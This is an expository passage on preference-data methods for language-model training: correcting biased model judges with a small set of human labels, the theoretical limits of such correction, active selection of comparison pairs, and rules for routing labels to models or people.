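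An average gap can also hide opposite errors on different kinds of prompt, as it did in Cui and colleagues' comparison. Developers can measure the gap separately for each kind, but dividing 200 pairs among ten kinds leaves 20 for each. With the error rates in the example, the standard error of each gap would be almost 10 points, as large as the gap.

### Estimates from known error rates

Another correction starts from the judge's rates of error, in the way that epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, people prefer A in 116 of the 200 pairs, and the judge agrees in 106 of them, or 91.4%. People prefer B in the other 84, and the judge wrongly picks A in 30 of them, or 35.7%. If θ is the true share of pairs in which people prefer A, the judge should pick A in a share

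p = 0.914 θ + 0.357 (1 − θ)

Solving for θ with p = 0.70 gives 61.6%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

If developers knew the two rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and they would need no new human labels. If they estimate the rates from the same 200 pairs, the standard error is 4.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The formula divides by the difference between the two rates (0.557 here), which magnifies any error in them. Even with unlimited judge labels, the method beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has a smaller variance than this method in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations.

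Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge's error rates to certify that a model fails less often than some limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable responses. A model exactly at the limit would have 14% of its responses flagged (0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95%). To pass, a model's flagged share must be below 14% by a margin that allows for uncertainty about both rates. All the practical methods they compared did worse than a version that used the exact rates, a difference they call the "oracle gap". Their test has less statistical power than PPI, but it shows developers which kind of error the judge makes.

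A compromise is to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives a range for each rate from the human labels, then fits the rates and the model's failure rate together. This lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Fitting separate rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias, which more data will not remove if the assumed rates are fixed and slightly wrong.

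Reusing a judge's error rates across the models it grades can be badly misleading, though it would save many labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judge quality with Youden's J, the difference between two rates that appears in the formula. It is 0 for an uninformative judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B. When those two models were compared using shared error rates, the less accurate one ranked higher with high confidence.

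In one of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction eventually became worse than the judge's uncorrected verdicts. Developers therefore need some human labels for each model even to check whether sharing the correction is safe. The problem is worse in training, where every update changes the model that the judge is grading.

### Debiased DPO

Training needs a corrected signal for the policy to learn from, and a corrected average does not provide one. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the same subtraction to the training loss, in a method they call debiased direct preference optimisation (DB-DPO):

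debiased loss = loss on the judge-labelled pairs − average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

The average is taken over the pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. When the judge and the human agree on a pair, the two losses are equal, so only the pairs they disagree on contribute to the correction.

Let m be the reward difference r(A) − r(B) that DPO computes from the policy's probabilities, and let σ be the logistic function. The loss is −ln σ(m) if the label is A and −ln σ(−m) if it is B. When the judge picks A and the human picks B, the loss on the judge's label minus the loss on the human's label is −m. Subtracting this difference adds m to the loss, so training lowers the reward of A relative to B. When the judge picks B and the human picks A, the correction subtracts m instead.

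In the style example, suppose for simplicity that the policy has the same reward difference m for every pair. Training on the judge's labels alone gives σ(m) = 0.70, and training on the pooled labels gives 0.698. With the correction, disagreements add (0.15 − 0.05)m to the loss, which moves the minimum to σ(m) = 0.60, the preference that PPI estimated.

A real policy can assign a different reward difference to every pair. The correction is linear in m and has no minimum of its own, so a policy that memorised the human-labelled pairs could keep lowering the loss by making m more extreme on each disagreement, without learning anything about other pairs. Xia and colleagues' guarantees assume bounded rewards and a limit on the complexity of the policy class, which rule this out.

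Their bound on the policy's shortfall contains the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate reduces that part of the bound as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

Correction is also harder when the two sets of responses come from different generators, for example when the human labels come from an old public dataset and the judge labels responses from the current model. Suppose the judge overrates A by 20 points on pairs with a long answer but doesn't overrate it on other pairs. If pairs with a long answer make up 25% of the human-labelled data and 75% of the current model's output, the average gap is 5 points on the human-labelled data but 15 points on the current model's output. Weighting the long pairs in the human-labelled data by 3 and the others by 1/3 gives the correct gap of 15 points.

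In general, the weight of a pair is its probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the old one. These probabilities are often unknown, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell which generator a pair came from and derive the weights from its output. Weighting cannot help with kinds of response that are missing from the human-labelled data.

The experiments tested the method on three tasks, each with a deliberately biased judge. For film reviews with positive sentiment, the judge favoured the first response when two scores were close. For summaries, it favoured longer ones, and for dialogue, it favoured responses it would likely have generated itself. The judges agreed with the reference labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had reference labels.

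The table compares win rates for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, debiased DPO, and DPO with reference labels on every pair. The win rates are against the starting model's continuations for sentiment, the dataset's reference summaries for summarization, and the dataset's preferred responses for dialogue.

| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
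| Sentiment, reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiasing closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed labels and full reference labels. The dialogue gains are uncertain because each win rate there has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, which does not account for variation between training runs.

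The number of reference labels mattered more than the reweighting. When Haiku judged the summaries, debiased DPO with 10% reference labels won 73.4% of comparisons, and ordinary DPO with 30% won 72.5%. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the win rates were about equal, at 72.5% and 72.9%. Replacing the estimated weights with equal ones lowered the debiased win rate by only about half a point with either judge.

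A sentiment reward model supplied the reference labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks, so no new human ratings were used. The experiments therefore show that a small number of labels from one model can partly correct a weaker, biased model. Human ratings would probably make the correction noisier, because people disagree more with one another and change their minds. The main comparisons also lack a policy trained on the 20% of reference labels alone, which would show how much the biased labels contributed.

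Xia and colleagues also propose debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of a fixed reference model, and corrects that estimate using weighted human labels. The policy is trained to increase the corrected estimate under a KL penalty, and the judge compares new responses at each step.

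DIPO's results were mixed. On summaries, compared with the same kind of training on mixed labels, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% under Haiku but lowered it from 67.7% to 67.0% under GPT-6 Luna. DIPO+, which adds a second term computed from the human labels, reached 75.8% under Haiku and 72.2% under GPT-6 Luna. The extra term also halves the effective strength of the KL penalty, so some of DIPO+'s advantage may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

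### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most need this correction when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge, but that is also when it saves the fewest gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of gold labels needed.

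When a judge makes as many errors as the model it evaluates, its rejections don't reliably identify failures. Suppose a model gives 900 good responses and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 errors. If the judge catches 60 of the bad responses, it wrongly accepts the other 40, so its remaining 60 errors must be good responses that it rejects. Half of the 120 responses it rejects are therefore good. This proportion is the same however many bad responses it catches.

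In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 bad responses and 100 good ones, so its 800 acceptances are all correct and half of its 200 rejections are wrong. The variance of a gold label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, and averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 once the judge's verdict is known. Each gold label combined with the judge's verdicts is therefore as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 gold labels alone. The same calculation for any success rate b of at least one half gives a ceiling of 2b, which approaches 2 as b approaches 1.

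In the worst case, the judge accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information, yet it still agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time. A high agreement rate therefore does not guarantee any saving in human ratings.

The theorem assumes that each response either passes or fails, and that the judge agrees with the gold labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model succeeds. The estimator must be unbiased and treat the judge as a black box. In the newest version, Dorner and colleagues also specify that the gold labels form an independent random sample, so the limit does not cover methods that choose which responses people label. They extend the result to judges that give probabilities, but only for PPI. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could make each gold label worth at most four.

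These are upper limits, and actual savings are usually smaller. In the style example, A's success rate is 58% and the judge is right 80% of the time, so the limit of two does not apply. Even so, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth only about 1.5 labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on the MT-Bench chat comparisons. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

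Skipping the correction is worse, because a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 and 5 more right, for a true score of 85, while model Y gets the same 80 and 15 more right, for a true score of 95. Graded against the judge's answers, X scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and Y scores 85 because it shares only 5.

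For the strongest models, then, a judge of similar ability can reduce the gold labels needed for an evaluation from 1,000 to 500, but not to 50. The theorem applies to estimates of an average score and does not set a corresponding limit for training. Deliberate sampling is one way to save more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) used it to estimate a judge's reliability with 32.5% fewer labels.

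Larger savings in human ratings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. Checking a proof, for example, is often easier than finding one. But judging whether a condolence letter will comfort its reader may take much the same understanding as writing it, so a developer has less reason to expect the judge to be better than the model it judges.

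## Which comparisons are worth rating

When people rate a random sample of pairs, they spend much of their time on comparisons whose outcome was easy to predict. Active learning instead selects the pairs whose labels would be most useful. The developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled pairs and uses an acquisition function to score each pair's usefulness. People rate a batch of the highest-scoring pairs, the developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats with new scores.

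Ratings chosen this way are less suitable for measuring a judge's average bias, because that measurement relies on a random sample. If developers send raters half of the doubtful pairs and one in twenty of the others, they have to weight each doubtful pair by 2 and each other pair by 20 to get an unbiased average. If they send only the top-scoring pairs, weighting can't help, because they have no ratings for the rest.

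### Uncertainty that a label can reduce

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 50% chance of winning in two comparisons. In the first, the answers concern a subject missing from the training data, and any rater who knew the subject would pick A. The second is the pair of condolence letters, over which careful readers split evenly. A label on the first pair would correct the model's estimate, while more labels on the second would mostly confirm the split it already predicts.

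A single prediction of 50% cannot distinguish these cases, but an ensemble can. Developers train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the labels settle the question and to disagree where they don't. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, score a pair by

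H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. If half the models give A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the pair scores 0.53. If every model predicts 50%, the pair scores 0. The distinction matters a good deal in practice, because human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons in this kind of data, and no amount of labelling removes that disagreement.

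Training many complete language models would take a lot of compute, so Melo and colleagues keep one language model fixed and train an ensemble of small networks on its internal summaries of the text. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ensemble with two extra penalties. The first keeps rewards centred near zero. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between rewards, so without this penalty the networks' scores could drift apart even when the networks agree about every pair. The second keeps each network close to its own random starting values. Without it, the networks may converge on one solution and appear more certain than the data justify.

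Disagreement within an ensemble, even a well-built one, doesn't reveal errors that all its members share. If they all learn from a judge that favours long answers, they will too, and the acquisition function will skip the pairs where a human label would have exposed the mistake.

### The information in an even pair

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, there is a simple expression for how much one label reveals about the reward difference d = r(A) − r(B). Let p be the chance that a rater picks A. The slope of the label's log-probability with respect to d is 1 − p if A wins and −p if B wins. The slope averages zero, and its variance is

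p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this variance the Fisher information. It is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so one label on the even pair gives about as much information about d as five on the lopsided pair. After n labels, the standard error of d is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). With 100 labels, that is 0.2 for the even pair and 0.46 for the lopsided pair.

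Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, turned the expression into a pairing rule modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar scores. They tested it with simulated raters on 100 items with hidden ratings. The rule needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. But every item in the simulation had a separate rating to estimate, whereas a reward model can learn about a new answer from labels on similar ones, which leaves fewer comparisons for careful pairing to save.

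It also means that an even split is not enough to make a pair informative. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The information from a label is then p(1 − p) times the matrix z zᵀ. Two copies of the same letter would split raters evenly, but z would be zero, so the label would carry no information. Liu and colleagues point out that a good comparison combines a large difference in features with a p that isn't close to 0 or 1.

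Careless raters create a further problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing A as α + βΔ, where Δ is the reward difference a rater would perceive after considering everything relevant. β falls as the relevant information becomes harder to take in, and α is a tendency to choose one side regardless. With α and β held fixed, a label's information about Δ is β²p(1 − p). If a long, difficult pair has β = 0.2 and splits evenly, each label carries 0.01 units of information, about a fifth as much as a label on a 95-to-5 pair that raters read properly. At β = 0, the labels look random and carry no information about considered preferences. An acquisition function that favors even splits will select many pairs that raters haven't read properly, and these may be the ones that most need a slower rater.

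People also label pairs more consistently when the answers differ more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes getting larger differences by comparing responses to different prompts. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, labels on these easier pairs would be more consistent but less informative. Easier pairs could well be more useful, though, if raters handle close pairs worse than the formula assumes.

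### Acquisition functions

Suppose an ensemble gives these plausible ranges for the rewards of four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −3.3 | −2.7 |

A maximum-uncertainty rule called InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome has the widest range of plausible probabilities. Here it picks B and C, because B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 50% to 97%. A and D would be a poor choice, because A's chance of winning lies between 98.8% and 99.6%.

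To find the best response, Thompson sampling draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest draw. It repeats this until it has a different second response. In this example it always picks A and B, because C's highest plausible reward is no higher than the lowest plausible reward of either. The method keeps exploring responses with wide ranges as long as they have some chance of being the best, without using labels on responses that have none.

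Optimal design evaluates the set of labels as a whole. Its D-optimal version chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible reward models. Suppose the reward depends on two unrelated features, with 9 units of information about the first and 1 about the second. The determinant is 9 × 1 = 9. Another unit about the first feature would raise it to 10, and another about the second would raise it to 18, so the rule chooses a comparison that adds information about the second. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this approach to language models, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents it as a better-founded alternative to rules of thumb.

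Developers usually collect labels in batches, and any rule that scores pairs one at a time may fill a batch with similar pairs, because an ensemble that is uncertain about one is probably uncertain about the others. When Melo and colleagues used the entropy score described above, about 30% of the prompts in a typical batch were duplicates, and on summaries of Reddit posts the score did no better than random choice. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts that lie far from others and have few labelled neighbours, and it updates the bonus after every selection within a batch. It needed 33% fewer human labels than random choice on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. The test measured how well a reward model predicted real human preferences, which are rarely used in this literature, but it did not involve a policy.

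In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reported another early success, this time in training policies. They chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. GPT-4 supplied the labels. Win rates rose by 1% to 6% on average for models of about a billion parameters.

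### Which answer is better, and by how much

Optimal design is meant to estimate rewards precisely, but a reward model often needs only to put two answers in the right order. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the standard criteria therefore waste labels. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that minimises the largest uncertainty, known as G-optimal design, would select the first pair, even though its range of 1 to 5 already shows which answer is better. The second pair's range, −0.3 to 0.7, includes zero, so either answer could be better.

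Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it selects the second. In one constructed case, d unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except for one with a small difference ε. A G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels to order them all correctly, because it keeps requesting labels for pairs whose order is already clear. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal method and 200 for the greedy rule.

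Zhao and Jun also developed a more elaborate method. They proved that the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided preferences are not too lopsided. The proofs assume that a fixed set of features captures the reward exactly and that no pair is a tie.

On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model. Models trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and caught up later. The greedy rule combines both criteria, which is probably why it did well throughout. When the reward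 models were used to pick the best of eight responses, the greedy rule's gains over D-optimal design were smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Counting correctly ordered pairs treats every mistake as equally serious, though. Estimating a reward difference with a standard error half its size takes about 1,600 labels when the difference is 0.1 and about 20 when it is 1. Yet a policy that gives the worse answer in the first case loses only a tenth as much reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in the reward model carry over to the model trained with it.

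### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues tested that connection by comparing nine ways of choosing pairs. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had 30 open models answer each one. The models came from 12 families and ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the pool contained both very good and very bad answers.

The loop handled 64 prompts at a time. The ensemble estimated a reward and an uncertainty for each answer, and the selection method picked two answers per prompt. A judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored both on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers retrained the ensemble on the growing dataset and moved on to the next 64 prompts. They used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

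Two proposed methods aim to pair responses that differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random value from each response's plausible range of quality and takes the best response, then draws again and takes the worst. In the four-response example, it would pair A or B with D. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin. In the example, it would pick A and D.

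The downstream column gives the gain over a starting average score of 0.506 on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat. The last column gives the reward model's gain over its starting score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Method | Pair chosen | Answers scored per prompt | Downstream gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
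| UltraFeedback rule | Best of four random answers and one of the others | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely best answers | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Safest choice and its strongest rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
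| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible advantage | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For training the policy, the three established active methods did worse than random choice, while DRTS gained nearly three times as much as random choice did. Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Both methods also did well with prompts from other datasets and with two alternatives to DPO. DeltaQwen, which applies Geng and colleagues' rule of preferring the larger model's answer, had the highest downstream score with DPO but did much worse with the alternatives.

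The results for reward models are less clear. InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a meaningful difference on that benchmark. When they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the gain from random choice in its single run. The downstream gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

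No people rated anything in these experiments. More than half of the downstream advantage of DRTS over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that itself relies on a model judge. The ensemble also started with an advantage, because its fixed language model was a strong reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data. A method that chooses among 30 answers reduces only the labeling needed, because it must still generate all 30.

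### What a label does to the policy

InfoMax may look for the right pairs if the aim is to estimate rewards, but DPO uses a label differently. When training begins, the policy is identical to the starting model, so its implied reward difference m is zero for every pair. Differentiating the DPO loss at m = 0 shows that a label for A pushes m up with a strength of ½, and a label for B pushes it down with the same strength. If raters choose A with probability p, the average push is

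p × ½ − (1 − p) × ½ = p − ½

| Share of raters choosing A | Information about the reward difference | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The two quantities move in opposite directions, because p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)². Labels on an even pair are the most informative about its reward difference, but their effects on the policy cancel out on average. When a pair is lopsided, its labels reveal little about the exact difference, but nearly all of them push the policy the same way. This calculation covers only the first step of training, and the effect on the policy also depends on what the answers share with other answers. Still, it fits the results of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB tended to compare two strong answers, while DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a strong answer with a much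 weaker one.

The large-gap pairs that train a policy best usually don't need expert ratings. If 95% of raters would choose A, an inexpensive judge can usually supply the label. DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest downstream score. Careful human ratings are probably worth more on close or unfamiliar comparisons, where they can correct the reward model or judge. The corrected model can then label the large-gap pairs for training the policy.

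A predicted gap is the real difference between two answers plus the reward model's error, so the pairs with the largest predicted gaps tend to be those where the error inflates the gap most. If the reward model overrates length, for example, DRTS will favour pairs with one long and one short answer. Human ratings of some of the selected pairs would show how often this happens.

### When random choice does as well

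Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy being trained writes all the answers. They compared the selection method that Muldrew and colleagues had proposed with random choice, giving both the same number of labels. They used four policies with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to GPT-5. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the model it started from.

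Averaged over seeds, random choice had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations, including all six with GPT-5 family judges. With GPT-5 as judge and Qwen 2.5 7B as policy, random choice won 54.7% of comparisons and active selection won 49.0%. In one harmlessness test with GPT-5-mini, the figures were 85.1% and 66.4%. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Ye and Benton used a different loop and different selection rules, and also found no benefit from choosing which samples to label.

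Active selection seemed to protect one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When it trained on randomly chosen pairs from harmlessness prompts, its scores on seven tests of general ability fell by an average of 9.6 points with labels from a reward model called Beaver and 12.4 points with labels from DeBERTa. With active selection, its scores barely changed. The random runs varied widely, so one or two runs with very large drops probably account for most of the average loss.

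Active selection did not reliably protect against large losses. On UltraFeedback prompts with DeBERTa as judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random choice. With another judge, the three smaller policies each lost more than 9 points on average under random choice, and two of them also did under active selection. Three seeds are too few to measure the risk of a rare collapse.

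The selection method favours pairs with a large implied reward difference, in the hope that the policy is confidently wrong about them. If the policy is usually right about them, their labels change it little, which could explain some of these results. For a difference of 3, DPO gives the update a weight of only 0.05 if the label agrees with the policy, and 0.95 if it disagrees. If the policy is right about 90% of such pairs, the average weight is 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which the policy has no preference. The average exceeds 0.5 only if the policy is wrong more often than right. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for why the method worked at first on Llama 2 7B but later fell behind random selection.

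Lin and colleagues propose scoring a pair by how the gradient of its reward difference compares with the gradients of pairs already selected. A pair scores highly if it would change the model in a direction that earlier labels did not cover. In tests that used a reward model instead of human raters, the method beat random choice on three models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. But the researchers say selection methods tend to perform alike on very noisy data and on larger models.

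Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already contain most of the knowledge alignment training needs, and that answers sampled from the policy are varied enough for random selection to work well. Their experiments cannot settle this for the largest models, and the researchers tested only one selection method. It may matter more that their pool came from a single policy, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could compare answers from a 671-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Several answers from the same model offer far fewer large differences in quality to select for.

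### When selection should pay

Active selection is most useful when each label takes a lot of money or expert time. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice, about 20 times as long. The three extra minutes of computing are hard to justify if a model supplies labels for a few cents each, but they matter little if an expert spends ten minutes on a single comparison. If selection reduced the number of labels needed by a third, as BAL-PM did on the Reddit summaries, it would save about $2,000 on a dataset of 100,000 pairs at Lee and colleagues' price of $0.06 per model label. On 3,000 expert ratings at ten minutes each, it would save about 167 hours of work.

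A varied pool matters too, because selection can only help if some pairs are much more useful than others. Before paying for labels, developers can check how widely the ensemble's scores differ across the pool and how many prompts are near-duplicates.

Random choice is weakest for rare but important cases. If one prompt in 500 concerns a bereavement, a random batch of 1,000 pairs will contain two on average and none about 14% of the time. Collecting 50 such comparisons at random would take about 25,000 ratings. A method that favors unfamiliar prompts could find them much sooner, although Melo and colleagues warn that their method might also score nonsense highly. Developers who already know which cases matter can sample those more heavily, without an acquisition function.

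They can't do that for problems nobody has thought of, and an ensemble whose members share a bias won't find those problems either, so it is sensible to reserve some ratings for randomly chosen pairs. Setting aside 200 of 1,000 ratings would leave 800 for selected pairs and provide the random sample needed to measure the judge's bias.

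## Who should rate, a model or a person

Once developers have selected a comparison, they can give it to a model or to a person. Routing is the rule that decides which. People usually cost more, so a comparison should go to a person only if

(chance the model is wrong − chance the person is wrong) × cost of a wrong label > extra price of the person

By Lee and colleagues' estimates, a person's label costs $0.61 more than a model's. If the model would be wrong 30% of the time and the person 10%, the person is worth paying for when a wrong label does more than about $3 of damage. If both would be wrong 30% of the time, the person isn't worth the extra money, however much damage a wrong label does.

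Developers don't know in advance how likely a model judge is to be right, so they have to estimate it. They can ask the judge the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer, or train a second model to predict the judge's errors. They can also decide based on the stakes, for example by having a person rate every answer about suicide, even if the judge is probably right.

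### Why a confident judge can be wrong

Routing the cases a model is unsure about to people can help even when people are less accurate than the model overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a model rating factual accuracy was right 87.7% of the time, single human raters 75.1%, and majority votes 80.6%. When people rated only the cases where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the combined accuracy was 89.3%, with about one in eight fewer errors than the model made alone. The model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the cases it was unsure about.

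A judge's confidence can match its accuracy on average but be too high for some kinds of comparison. Suppose a judge is 95% confident about each of 1,000 comparisons and gets 950 right. It could get 792 of 800 factual comparisons right (99%) but only 158 of 200 comparisons between condolence letters (79%). A rule that sends people only the low-confidence cases would send them none of these letters. Asking the judge again wouldn't reveal a consistent preference for comforting letters either.

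*RLTHF* (2025) instead uses predicted error to choose which labels people check. A general-purpose model labels the whole dataset, a reward model trains on those labels, and its scores show which groups of labels are probably wrong. People check those groups, and the next reward model trains on the corrected labels and the ones that already looked correct. This should catch isolated mistakes well, but not biases that the reward model has learned from the first model's labels.

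*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a particular mix of human and AI labels, then chooses the mix with the highest predicted performance. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. This fits the routing rule above, since a model is usually right on the easiest prompts and people may also be wrong on the hardest.

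### CoAct: routing by self-consistency

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines self-labelling with a limited number of checked labels. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. If six reach the same final answer, that answer has a consistency of 0.75. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one. In each of four rounds, an outside "oracle" checks 300 of these pairs and reverses the wrong ones. The policy then trains on the checked pairs and on its own labels for the remaining high-consistency problems.

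Some of the 300 checks go to the least consistent problems. The rest go to high-consistency problems that look unfamiliar, meaning that the model's internal representation of them is far from its representations of problems the oracle has confirmed it got right. In the last round with Llama 3 8B, 83% to 87% of the pairs picked for unfamiliarity were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% of the least consistent pairs picked from the same high-consistency group.

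The table gives accuracy in per cent after four rounds. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains competition problems, and the WebInstruct questions are about physics. The middle column shows the accuracy of the best of four other ways of choosing pairs for the oracle.

| Policy and test | Before training | Best other method | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
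| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct led by 0.3 to 4.8 points, less than the 4 to 8 points stated in the paper's introduction. The policy's own labels helped where it was already fairly competent. On GSM8K, Llama reached 36.4% with oracle labels alone and 41.2% with its own labels added. On MATH, where it started at 4.6%, its own labels added only 0.2 points.

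Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on the benefit of mixing the two kinds of label. If a fraction ε of the model's labels are wrong at random, each counts for (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label. With 20% errors that is 0.36, so 3,000 such labels would add as much as 1,080 clean ones. But the proof assumes that errors are random and symmetric, so it does not cover mistakes that a model repeats with confidence.

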